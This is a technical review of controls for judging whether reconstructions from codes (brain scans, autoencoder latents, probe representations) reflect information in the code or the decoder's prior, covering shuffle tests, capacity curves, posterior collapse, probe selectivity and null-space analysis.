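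The fall from 0.70 to −0.70, even though it is large, shows only that the decoder uses the topic number, because a code containing nothing else produces the same fall. Shuffling codes within a topic leaves the score at 0.70, since code A is the same for every input in a topic. The unchanged score reveals that code A lacks the detail needed to distinguish those inputs.

The full shuffle adds no information if the decoder returns the average of all originals that share a code, which is the best output under squared error, because the new score can be calculated from the original FVE. The variance of such a decoder's outputs is FVE times the total variance. After a full shuffle, the output is unrelated to the original, so the two variances add up to an error of (1 + FVE) times the total variance, and the new score is −FVE.

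For code B, the same-topic shuffle keeps the topic but replaces the detail with detail from another input. Losing the original detail adds 0.30 to the error, and including the wrong detail adds another 0.15. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is 0.30 below the real score of 0.85. A decoder that knows only the topic scores 0.70, so the true gain from the detail in code B is 0.15.

The two numbers differ because a swap removes correct detail, which accounts for 0.15 of the loss, and inserts incorrect detail, which accounts for another 0.15. The trained decoder can't detect that the detail is wrong, so it reproduces it in full. A retrained decoder learns to ignore the detail in its codes and outputs the topic mean instead. The factor of two is a general result. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that when a prediction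 is a sum of separate contributions, shuffling one input raises the squared error by twice the variance of its contribution.

An experimenter can get the right answer without retraining by running the decoder on many same-topic codes for each original, averaging the outputs, and scoring the average. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) traces the discrepancy to the order of scoring and averaging. A shuffle test scores each swapped output and then averages the errors, whereas a model that lacked the input would average the outputs first. With m codes, the wrong detail shrinks to 0.15/m of the variance. For code B, ten codes give an FVE of 0.685 and a drop of 0.165, close to the true 0.15.

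If the decoder outputs probabilities, the same approach means averaging them before taking the logarithm. The approach doesn't suit scores that reward realistic pictures, because the average of many pictures is blurry.

### Realistic pictures from brain scans

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, by Shirakawa and colleagues, makes the most thorough use of these controls. It examines two methods that reconstruct very realistic pictures from brain activity, StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both start from functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels while a person looks at a picture. A linear model, the translator, converts this activity into features of the picture, including CLIP features of the kind normally computed from a caption. A text-to-image generator then produces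 a picture from these features. In this report's terms, the brain activity is the code, and the translator and generator together are the decoder.

For comparison, Shirakawa and colleagues ran iCNN, an older method that two of them had helped to develop. It searches for an image whose features in an object-recognition network match those translated from brain activity. All three methods worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has 30,000 recordings for each of its eight participants, although StableDiffusionReconstruction did slightly worse than in its original paper.

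The researchers then tested the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that the categories in its test photographs don't appear in the training set. The test also includes artificial shapes that are absent from training. Deeprecon had no captions, so crowd workers wrote five for every training image. The two text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the targets much less. When a participant had viewed a simple geometric shape, they produced a realistic picture that looked nothing like it. The pictures from iCNN remained faithful on both datasets. The comparison was by eye and used one participant from each dataset, but the errors on the shapes were large enough to see without fine judgement. Kriegeskorte and Douglas had recommended unnatural images of this sort for such tests.

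The success on NSD owed much to the similarity between its training and test pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the pictures' caption features and found about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". Test pictures fell into the same clusters as training pictures and often closely matched a training picture in their cluster, even in layout.

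To measure how much the translator depended on this overlap, the researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training set, such as all pictures of skiing, and tested on the removed pictures. The translated features then drifted towards other clusters. The translator's accuracy at identifying the correct cluster often fell to 0%, far below that of a control trained on the same number of pictures with no cluster removed. Pairwise identification still often stayed above chance, so that score would not have revealed the failure.

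A harder identification test supported the same conclusion. Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the translated features were closer to the true test picture than to any of the 8,859 training pictures. CLIP features almost never were, even though the test pictures came from familiar clusters. The features used by iCNN did moderately well.

#### Output dimension collapse

The explanation is partly algebraic. Let y₁ to y_N be the features of the N training pictures. A translator fitted by ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, always gives an output of the form

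ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The weights m depend on the new brain scan, but the features they multiply come from the training set. If the training pictures lie in a few clusters, the outputs stay near the small subspace that those clusters span, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They also expect it in nonlinear translators, which may be more prone to it because they fit the training data more flexibly.

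More data of the same kind does not help. In simulations with 500,000 training samples, a translator trained on few clusters identified a new one 0% of the time. When the researchers added clusters but kept the number of samples fixed, the success rate on new clusters rose to match the rate on familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the dimension of the features. This is encouraging, because filling the whole feature space would take exponentially many. In *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, Otsuka (2025) describes a diagnostic that needs no brain data, so experimenters can check a dataset for the problem before they scan anyone. Otsuka also works out when it helps to let the translator select a few relevant voxels.

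#### The recovery check

A null code shows what the decoder produces with no information. Shirakawa and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they bypassed the brain data and gave each generator the true features of the target picture. This recovery check measures the reconstruction ceiling, the best result the generator could reach if the translator made no errors.

The text-guided methods returned pictures that had the right subject but didn't look like the originals, while iCNN came close to the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, the features for the rough first image were enough to recover the picture well, but the CLIP features were not. Even if brain activity had been translated perfectly into CLIP features, much of the picture's appearance would still have come from the generator. Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that the realistic reconstructions were largely a mixture of classification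 into known categories and invented detail.

### Keeping the best of several outputs

For each test picture, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images and kept the one most similar to the target, which also made the StableDiffusionReconstruction results look better. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this selection with null codes. They shuffled each voxel's values across all test pictures, separately for every voxel, so that each artificial scan mixed activity from many real ones. Keeping the best of five gave them images that convincingly resembled the targets, even when every feature came from shuffled activity.

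Selecting an image this way adds information that didn't come from the code, because someone has to look at the original to decide which image is closest. A choice among five can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The outputs also cluster around a few dozen subjects, so chance matches are not rare. If a generator picked one of 40 equally common subjects at random, it would get the right subject on the first try for about 25 of 1,000 test pictures, which is enough to fill a figure.

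Reporting only the best of several draws raises the score even when the code and decoder stay the same. If the scores of repeated draws are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Suppose a decoder's images have an average similarity of 0.50 to their target, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between draws. The best of five would then have an average similarity of about 0.62.

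Applying the same selection to the null code removes most of the unfairness but may not remove all of it, because a null code may give more varied outputs than a real one, and selection helps more when outputs vary more. Scoring every draw, or one picked at random, is simpler. The Brain-Diffuser team did not select by similarity, and in a later report the team showed three images picked at random from five.

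Researchers can also choose which participants, targets and runs to show. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* raises this concern in a reanalysis of a 2024 paper by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, which reported reconstructions of imagined pictures. The paper's main figures showed one participant, and the results for the others, in the supplement, looked noticeably worse. In the reanalysis, the published code produced poorer images even for that participant on targets that the figures had left out. Repeated runs on the same brain data gave visibly different images, and none consistently reached the quality of the showcased examples. The reanalysis describes selection of the best run as only a possibility, but readers of the original paper could not have ruled it out because the paper did not explain how the images were chosen.

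### Neural dependence and a reporting checklist

The review of imagined pictures by Zhang and colleagues combines the null-code controls into a single number. Its neural dependence, written Λ, is the drop in score when the decoder receives the wrong brain activity:

Λ = E[score with real activity] − E[score with null activity]

The normalised version divides this by the amount by which the real score exceeds chance:

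Λ̃ = Λ / (E[score with real activity] − chance score)

The experiment feeds the trained pipeline activity from another trial while keeping the generator and its random seeds unchanged. The review recommends computing the resulting drop in score twice, once with activity from any other stimulus and once with activity from a different stimulus in the same category. A decoder that recovers only the category will pass the first test but fail the second.

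For example, Code A scores 99.2% in pairwise identification, where chance is 50%. A full shuffle lowers the score to 50%, so Λ̃ is 1, while a same-topic shuffle leaves it at 99.2%, so Λ̃ is 0.

Λ̃ depends heavily on the choice of score. With FVE, where chance is 0, the full shuffle gives Λ̃ = 1.40/0.70 = 2 for code A. Zhang and colleagues treat values above 1 as a warning of bias in the scoring method, but here the value exceeds 1 because squared error penalizes a swap twice. For code B, the same-topic shuffle gives 0.30/0.85 = 0.35, while individual detail accounts for 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 of the score. Anyone who uses the measure with squared error should average the swapped outputs before scoring them, or retrain.

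Rating studies can also use null codes. The review describes experiments in which raters chose between each reconstruction and another output of the same pipeline, made from different brain activity. Both images came from the same generator, so raters could not pick the right one by its realism. Under this protocol, a decoder called MindEye2 scored about 83% for pictures that participants saw and 50.2%, which is chance, for simple shapes that they imagined.

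Zhang and colleagues also propose ten items that a study of imagined pictures should report, and they check ten published studies against the list. Some items do not apply to every study.

| Item | Reported fully | Reported partly |
|---|---|---|
| Score with null activity, including the same-category version | 1 | 5 |
| Results on categories held out of training | 4 | 3 |
| Separate scores for visual detail and for meaning | 0 | 6 |
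| How vividly participants imagined, and its relation to the score | 0 | 2 |
| Recovery check on the generator | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters in the training data and overlap with the test set | 0 | 0 |
| Number of outputs per trial and the rule for selecting them | 3 | 2 |
| Training and test data split by whole episodes or sessions | 9 | 0 |
| Whether participants imagined, recalled or held a picture in mind | 9 | 0 |
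| Whether participants' eyes were open or closed | 2 | 1 |

No study reported every item that applied to it. The only study with a full null control predicted which object a person was imagining and did not generate a picture. In such a system, a mismatched trial scores at chance by construction, so the control only tests whether accuracy exceeds chance. None of the studies that reconstructed pictures reported a same-category null. No study included the recovery check or the analysis of clusters, although researchers could add both from existing data.

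These counts come from a single scoring pass by one rater, and six of the items were added after scoring had begun. Several of the studies predate the concerns behind the list. The counts describe what the studies reported and are not meant to rank their quality.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not validated the neural dependence measure on independent data, so how often it misses real dependence or signals it falsely is still unknown. They describe one false signal that no shuffle would catch. In the NSD-Imagery dataset, a letter on the screen tells participants which picture to imagine. A decoder trained on these trials could learn to recognise the brain's response to the letter and would then pass even the same-category test. To rule this out, they suggest decoding from a period when only the letter has appeared, or assigning the letters to different pictures.

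Even a sound positive result on the same-category test shows only that some information specific to the input reached the reconstruction. The visible detail in the picture may still come from the generator. The test also does not measure how much information the decoder needed, which is why methods such as BrainBits narrow the code in steps instead of replacing it.

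## Narrowing the code and changing the decoder

A null code removes all the information at once. An experimenter can also remove it in steps, by shrinking the code and recording the score at each size. This sweep measures how large the code has to be before the score stops rising. A second sweep keeps the codes fixed and changes the decoder, so any differences in the output must depend on the decoder.

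### The capacity curve

A plot of the score against the size of the code is a capacity curve. It needs two reference lines, the prior-only baseline at the bottom and the reconstruction ceiling at the top. A score's position between them is

share of range = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The example with 64 topics gives a simple curve. The table adds a 5-bit code that narrows the topic to two possibilities, assuming all topic means are equally far apart. It also extends code B by another 50 bits of detail.

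| What the code contains | Size in bits | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A pair of topics | 5 | 0.34 |
| The topic (code A) | 6 | 0.70 |
| The topic and half of the detail variance (code B) | 56 | 0.85 |
| The topic and three quarters of the detail variance | 106 | 0.93 |

The sixth bit raises the score by 0.36, and the next 50 bits together raise it by 0.15. The score curve bends sharply at 6 bits, where the code identifies the topic. Code A reaches 82% of code B's score, so an experimenter looking for the smallest code that keeps most of the performance may choose one that contains no individual detail.

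### BrainBits

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted capacity curves for three systems that use functional MRI to reconstruct what a person saw or heard. Two are the picture methods that Shirakawa and colleagues examined, Brain-Diffuser and the method of Takagi and Nishimoto. The third, by Tang and colleagues, reconstructs language.

Brain-Diffuser normally uses regression to predict three sets of picture features from about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas. BrainBits puts a bottleneck between the voxels and the features. One linear map compresses the voxels to L numbers, and a second predicts the features from those numbers. Mayo and colleagues trained both maps together on Brain-Diffuser's target features, repeated the training for every value of L, and left the picture generator unchanged. They kept the bottleneck linear so that it would not add meaningful computation.

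Training the bottleneck with the reconstruction method is laborious, but it produces numbers useful for reconstruction. A fixed compression such as principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which brain activity varies most, which may not be the ones that depend on the picture. Mayo and colleagues recommend PCA only for a rough estimate.

For the baseline, they retrained and tested each method on random numbers in place of the brain data. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true features of each picture, as in the recovery check. The language method has no equivalent ceiling because it doesn't generate text from predicted features. It uses a language model to generate candidates for the next word and keeps the one that best fits the recorded brain activity.

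With 50 numbers in place of about 14,000 voxels, Brain-Diffuser kept most of its performance:

| Measure | Approximate baseline and ceiling | Performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, modelled on human judgements of similarity | 0.15 to 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 to 0.88 | 95% |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 to 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 to 0.70 | 89% |

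About 20 numbers were enough to achieve most of the performance, and Takagi and Nishimoto's method showed a similar trend. That method has two separate maps from the brain, each with its own bottleneck, so a nominal size of 50 allows 100 numbers in total.

Such percentages depend on whether the baseline is subtracted. If a full method has a CLIP similarity of 0.80 and a narrowed version has 0.76, the narrowed version keeps 95% of the raw score. But against a baseline of 0.48, it keeps 0.28 of the 0.32 improvement, or 88%. Structural similarity has a range of only 0.15 from baseline to ceiling, so it can hardly separate a good reconstruction from a mediocre one.

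Mayo and colleagues also tried to predict properties of the picture from the bottleneck. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be predicted from a small bottleneck, and a larger one helped little. Predictions of the largest object's class, out of 61 classes, kept improving as the bottleneck grew. At every size, most of the weight fell on the same voxels in the periphery of the early visual cortex, and widening the bottleneck did not lead the method to draw on new areas.

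They concluded that these methods use relatively little of the recording and that many details in the pictures come from the generator's prior. The flat part of the curve supports the first claim in that more numbers brought little improvement. It does not show that the recording holds much unused information. Recordings are noisy and neighbouring voxels are correlated, so 50 well-chosen numbers might contain most of what a linear map can extract. An insensitive measure would also flatten the curve.

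#### Scores close to the baseline

The language results are harder to interpret. The method of Tang and colleagues starts from about 90,000 numbers covering the whole brain. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, it recovered 50% of its original performance on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, but only 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR, which compare their words. The method seems to need far more information from the brain than Brain-Diffuser does.

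But the baselines were already high, at about 0.79 on BERTScore and 0.18 on BLEU without brain data. The 50% must be a share of the improvement over the baseline, because half of the raw score would be far below 0.79. When the full method is barely better than its baseline, small fluctuations in the scores move the curve a long way. Mayo and colleagues warn that the required size may then be exaggerated. The 1,000-number bottleneck used only 5 to 20 effective dimensions, depending on the participant.

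The decoder wrote fluent text at every code size. In one original passage, the speaker talks about college and envies a woman's job washing dogs. From a single number, the decoder wrote about someone who runs to a bathroom and throws up. From the full recording, it wrote about a woman with a psychology degree who had moved to another state. It recovered the topic of college but guessed the degree and the move.

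#### Newer methods

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MoRE-Brain*, applied the same analysis to their own picture decoder and two competitors, MindEye2 and MindBridge. Their own method's performance fell the most as the bottleneck shrank, which they took as a sign that it relies on the brain data. MindEye2's CLIP similarity was about 0.8 even with random input and barely changed with bottleneck size. Wei and colleagues suspect that MindEye2 has learned to produce plausible CLIP features whatever the input.

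A flat curve on one measure is weak evidence about the whole system. CLIP similarity here is a cosine computed without subtracting the average picture's features, so a decoder that always returned something close to that average could score well, as with uncentred FVE. MindEye2's random baseline was low on other measures, and MindEye2 could not have succeeded with seen pictures in the rating experiments mentioned earlier if it ignored the brain data. A steep curve is also ambiguous, because a narrow bottleneck hurts a method that spreads its information over many dimensions more than one that concentrates it in a few.

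### Why dimensions are not bits

Fifty numbers stored at 32 bits each can hold 1,600 bits, but they may carry much less information, for instance if some nearly duplicate others. Mayo and colleagues checked for this by counting the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance. By this count, the 50-number bottleneck had an effective dimension of about 16, compared with an average of 2,257 for the brain recordings.

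The number of bits that 16 dimensions carry also depends on how precisely each dimension depends on the picture. For Gaussian signals, a dimension whose signal variance is s times its noise variance carries ½ log₂(1 + s) bits. If the two variances are equal, 16 independent dimensions carry 8 bits in total. If the signal variance is 15 times the noise variance, they carry 32. For comparison, naming one of the roughly 40 clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues found in the same collection of pictures takes about 5.3 bits.

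The number of dimensions needed also depends on the kind of decoder. A decoder with a lookup table can read the topic in code A from a single number between 1 and 64. A linear decoder needs 63 dimensions to reproduce 64 equally distant topic means, although the code carries 6 bits in both cases.

Alemi and colleagues give a striking example from a variational autoencoder with a 64-dimensional code. They trained one design on handwritten digits several times and changed only the weight β in the training objective, which is the reconstruction loss plus β times the rate. (The rate is an upper limit on the information in the code.)

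| β | Rate in nats | Reconstruction loss in nats | What the reconstructions preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | Nothing, for example an 8 comes back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | The digit and the width of the strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | The digit and its individual style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | Nearly every pixel |

All four codes have 64 dimensions, so the number of dimensions does not distinguish them. A capacity curve plotted against bits needs a code that either has a measurable rate, like this one, or is restricted to a fixed list of K values and so carries at most log₂ K bits. Mayo and colleagues name the second option, vector quantization, as future work. It would also allow smaller codes than their linear bottleneck, which cannot go below one number.

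### Decoders that learn to ignore the code

The first row of the table is an example of posterior collapse. The posterior is the distribution over codes that the encoder produces for a given input. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines collapse as the case where this distribution and the one implied by the decoder both match the fixed prior distribution over codes for every input, so the code carries no information about the input.

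Collapse results from how the objective penalizes information in the code. When β is 1, each nat in the code adds one nat to the objective, so it is worth including only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than a nat. A decoder that can already predict the data by itself gains little from the code. The first two rows of the table have almost the same total, 80.6 and 80.3 nats, although one code is empty and the other identifies the digit. Alemi and colleagues therefore urge researchers to report the rate and the reconstruction loss separately.

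Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into the problem with text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Their decoder was a language model that predicted each word from the code and the correct previous words. In nearly all training runs, the rate fell to zero and the system behaved like an ordinary language model. One remedy they found was to start training with no penalty on information in the code and increase the penalty gradually. The other was to weaken the decoder by hiding some of the previous words from it.

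In their tests, weakening the decoder made the variational autoencoder use its code more but predict the text worse. With the previous words visible, the autoencoder had a total loss of 101 nats per sentence, of which the code accounted for 2, while a plain language model had a loss of 100. With all previous words hidden, the autoencoder's total rose to 125 nats, with 15 in the code, and the plain model's loss rose to 135.

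The optimum of the objective only partly explains collapse. Bowman and colleagues observed that the decoder learns to ignore the code early in training, when predicting from previous words is easier, and that hardly any training signal reaches the encoder afterwards. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* also traces collapse to the course of training. Dang, Tran and Nguyen (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, proved for a linear model that when the decoder receives an input besides the code, correlation between that input and the output can also cause collapse.

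#### The latent in a robot policy

Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for training robots, has a decoder of this sort. It learns from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. During training, an encoder compresses the next 100 actions of the demonstration, 1,400 numbers in total, into a 32-dimensional code called the latent. The decoder has to reproduce the actions from the latent, the camera images and the robot's joint positions. The latent is supposed to capture differences in style between demonstrations. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstration to encode, so ACT sets the latent to zero.

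The original paper reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the comparison in the original code and could not reproduce the drop. In a first run with video-compressed images, the success rate was 45.2% without the encoder and 26.0% with it. Across ten pairs of training runs with the original images, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). The encoder could still have a moderate effect in either direction, and Kang did not identify what caused the published result.

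Success rates cannot show what the latent contains, so Kang also tested the reconstruction directly. The test takes one trained decoder and one batch of demonstrations, and computes the error twice, first with latents sampled from the encoder and then with zeros. The result is the relative reduction in error:

z-advantage = (error with zeros − error with sampled latents) / error with zeros

On the human demonstrations of a cube-handover task, Kang varied the weight β from 0.001 to the default of 10. The z-advantage was near zero at every weight. Even at the smallest, the rate was about 0.0021 nats, so the 32 dimensions together carried at most that much information on average. In the original code, replacing the latents with zeros or shuffling them between demonstrations changed the error by less than 1%.

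A null result like this could also come from a test that cannot detect anything, so Kang ran positive controls. On a different task, pushing an object across a plane, the same test gave a z-advantage of 14.4% at a weight of 0.01. On the cube task with the penalty removed, it gave 84%. These values come from a swap without retraining, so they may overstate what the latent adds to the images.

In another control, Kang fed the decoder noise instead of the encoder's output during training. The resulting policy succeeded in 74.0% of trials, compared with 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% without it.

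At the default weight, the penalty on information explains the collapse. Each nat adds 10 to the objective, while the entire reconstruction error is about 0.09, so even a perfect reconstruction would justify less than 0.01 nats. At a weight of 0.001, the same reduction in error would justify up to 90 nats, but the latent still went unused. Kang tried giving the encoder something useful to pass on by generating demonstrations in which a coin flip, whose outcome the decoder could not see at first, decided between a high and a low handover. At weights of 0.001 and above, the latents still gave little benefit. Much smaller weights made them useful for reconstruction, but at the smallest one the policies succeeded less often than those without an encoder.

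A latent that helps reconstruction may still not contain what its designers intended. From the latent of the model trained without a penalty, Kang could predict the average speed within the encoded actions, but not the speed, timing or smoothness of the whole demonstration, which are closer to what "style" means.

### Changing the decoder while the code stays fixed

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the code held 15 nats with a weaker decoder instead of 2, because the encoder and decoder trained together. Comparing decoders on a single code requires freezing the encoder, then training each decoder on the same stored codes.

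Researchers run such comparisons for practical reasons when they build image generators that first generate a code and then decode it into a picture. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) compares a standard decoder with a new one on the same generated codes. The content and layout of each picture stayed the same, but the rendering changed. The standard decoder's pictures had less fine detail than real photographs, and the new decoder made up about half of the difference. For these codes, then, the layout depends on the code, but part of the fine texture depends on the decoder.

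Changing the decoder can have a large effect on a score. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) ran different decoders on the same 50,000 codes and compared the resulting pictures with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Switching decoders improved the FID from 27.73 to 1.92. Much of that gap arose because the first decoder had been trained on codes built from 23 layers of a network, while these codes came from only seven. FID also measures how realistic a collection of pictures is, without comparing any of them to an original.

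Changing a decoder can make its outputs more realistic but less faithful. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) adapted a decoder to generated codes. This improved the generated pictures but lowered the structural similarity and pixel accuracy of reconstructions. A decoder sweep should therefore include at least one score that compares each output with its own original.

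Capacity and decoder can also vary together. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) trained 66 autoencoders that compress written reasoning into a few vectors, varying the capacity, the decoder and other choices. The code was meant for a second model, which had to generate such vectors from a question alone. The correlation between reconstruction quality and the accuracy of the decoded answers was −0.12. In one comparison, quadrupling the number of vectors raised reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4% but lowered answer accuracy from 53.2% to 32.3%, because the second model had more detail to get right.

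### How strong should the decoder be?

Language model researchers have argued about this problem with probes since 2019. A probe is a small decoder that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representation of it. If the probe is accurate, either the representation encodes parts of speech or the probe has learned to work them out from something else, such as the word's identity.

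#### The case for a selective probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can solve the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The memorised tags also work on the test sentences, because the same words recur there. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

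They kept the representation fixed, using the first layer of the language model ELMo, and varied the probe. The nonlinear probe in the table has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally good at real tags, but the nonlinear one is almost as good at random ones. Hewitt and Liang prefer the linear probe because less of its accuracy comes from memorisation. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would raise the probe's accuracy there even if that layer represented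 grammar no better.

They did not claim that simpler probes are always better. In finding which word another word depends on, the nonlinear probe reached 92.3% and the simpler one 89.0%, and they accepted that the simpler probe cannot extract some of this information.

#### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) drew the opposite conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the probe that predicts best gives the closest lower bound. A weak probe makes information look absent when it is only hard to extract. In this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict the property from it.

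Taken literally, the argument makes probing almost pointless. The vectors in a model such as BERT practically always identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They suggest that research should turn to how easily information can be extracted, which they found no good way to define. (They mention the usable information of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.)

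They still subtract a baseline, which comes from a second probe that sees only a fixed vector for each word, without the surrounding sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fixed vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's representation, so the sentence contributed 0.16 bits. Across eleven languages, BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five. Some of the differences were negative because the probes were imperfect.

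#### Two different questions

Pimentel and colleagues ask whether the code contains the information at all, and the strongest available decoder is the right choice for answering that. Hewitt and Liang ask how much a high score reflects the representation rather than what the probe has learned, and a decoder that can learn anything is poorly suited to that question.

A strong decoder is acceptable in a reconstruction test if it is compared with an equally strong baseline. A weak decoder has less of a prior to correct for, but a low score from it is inconclusive. Running both shows whether the result depends on the decoder. If the gain over the baseline hardly changes, it does not. If only the strong decoder shows a gain, the information is present but hard to extract.

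*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a small sweep of this sort. A nonlinear probe scored 0.969 where a linear one scored 0.961, and 0.525 where the linear one scored only 0.560, so using a linear probe did not cause the low score.

Later work has narrowed the dispute. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. The count includes the effort of learning the probe, so it is higher for a probe that has to memorise thousands of words.

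Control tasks remain in use, and the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But the representation can help a probe learn random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective in other tests still reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, and the paper questions the assumption that such accuracy comes from the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to identify makes random tags easy to learn, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also suggests.

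A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning would help the model reach the answer directly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, much like a same-category shuffle. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than the second control.

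#### Simple decoders with strong priors

A decoder's design is an unreliable guide to its strength, so a linear or small decoder isn't necessarily safe. For example, Pimentel and colleagues describe a "probe" with no learned parameters that looks up each word in the training data and returns the tag it had there, or the most common tag if the word is new. No probe can do better on the control task, except through lucky guesses on new words.

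Such a table would do well on real grammar too. In the English data, knowing only the word reduced uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 to 0.64 bits. The decoder for code A is also a lookup table, and even the linear translators that Shirakawa and colleagues studied depended on features stored from their training pictures.

The information stored in a decoder matters more than its number of layers. An experimenter can measure that information by giving the decoder only the input's category and scoring how much of the original it reconstructs correctly.

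## Checking which details the code determines

The controls so far measure what a code contributes on average, so they cannot show whether a particular detail, such as a lesion in a scan, came from the code or the decoder. To find out, an experimenter has to consider every realistic original that fits the code, a group that Iagaru and colleagues call the feasible set. Finding one original in this set that lacks the detail proves that the code does not determine it, but proving that no such original exists is much harder.

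### When the encoder is linear

If the encoder only takes weighted sums, algebra settles most of the matter. The code is z = Ax, where A is a matrix of weights, and every original splits into two parts:

x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which turns a code into the shortest vector that would produce it, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The code determines the first part. The second part, the null component, has no effect on the code, so a decoder can fill it in only by using its prior.

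For example, an original might have three pixels with brightness from 0 to 10, x = (8, 2, 6), and an encoder might store the average of the first two pixels and the value of the third. The rows of A are then (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the code is (5, 6). The part of x that the code determines is (5, 5, 6), and the null component is (3, −3, 0). If a decoder outputs (4, 6, 6), its output has the same code as the original, but the null component is (−1, 1, 0), so the second pixel is wrongly the brighter of the first two. Another decoder might output (8, 2, 6) because the first pixel was usually brighter by 6 in its training pictures. This output matches the original, but the difference between the first two pixels is still a guess.

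The same algebra applies to any detail that is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights w. The code determines this sum for every possible original exactly when (I − A⁺A)w = 0. For the sum of the first two pixels, w = (1, 1, 0) and the result is zero. For the first pixel alone, w = (1, 0, 0) and the result is (½, −½, 0), so the code does not determine that pixel.

Knowing which originals are realistic can narrow the possibilities. If the stored average were 9.5, the first pixel would have to lie between 9 and 10, because no pixel exceeds 10. The shrunken MNIST digits of Iagaru and colleagues are an extreme case. At least 640 of a digit's 784 dimensions have no effect on the small image, yet without noise each small image was still enough to identify its original. The null component therefore contains everything that requires a prior, but the code and the prior together may leave no doubt about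 some of it.

#### Mapping hallucinations in medical images

Bhadra and colleagues used this split to locate the errors that a prior causes in medical images. They also count directions that A nearly erases as part of the null space, because real measurements are noisy. If A shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, the pseudoinverse scales it back up by the same factor, so noise of 0.01 in the code becomes an error of 10.

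They define two maps for a reconstruction x̂. The measurement-space map, A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺z, shows where the reconstruction is inconsistent with the code, and computing it doesn't require the original. In the three-pixel example, the map for an output of (5, 7, 6) is (1, 1, 0), because the first two pixels average 6 instead of 5. The null-space map is the error in the null component, so computing it requires the original. For an output of (4, 6, 6), it is (−4, 4, 0).

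The null-space map shows only wrong guesses, since a correct guess has no error. Plotting the null component of the output, (I − A⁺A)x̂, shows everything the decoder supplied and doesn't require the original.

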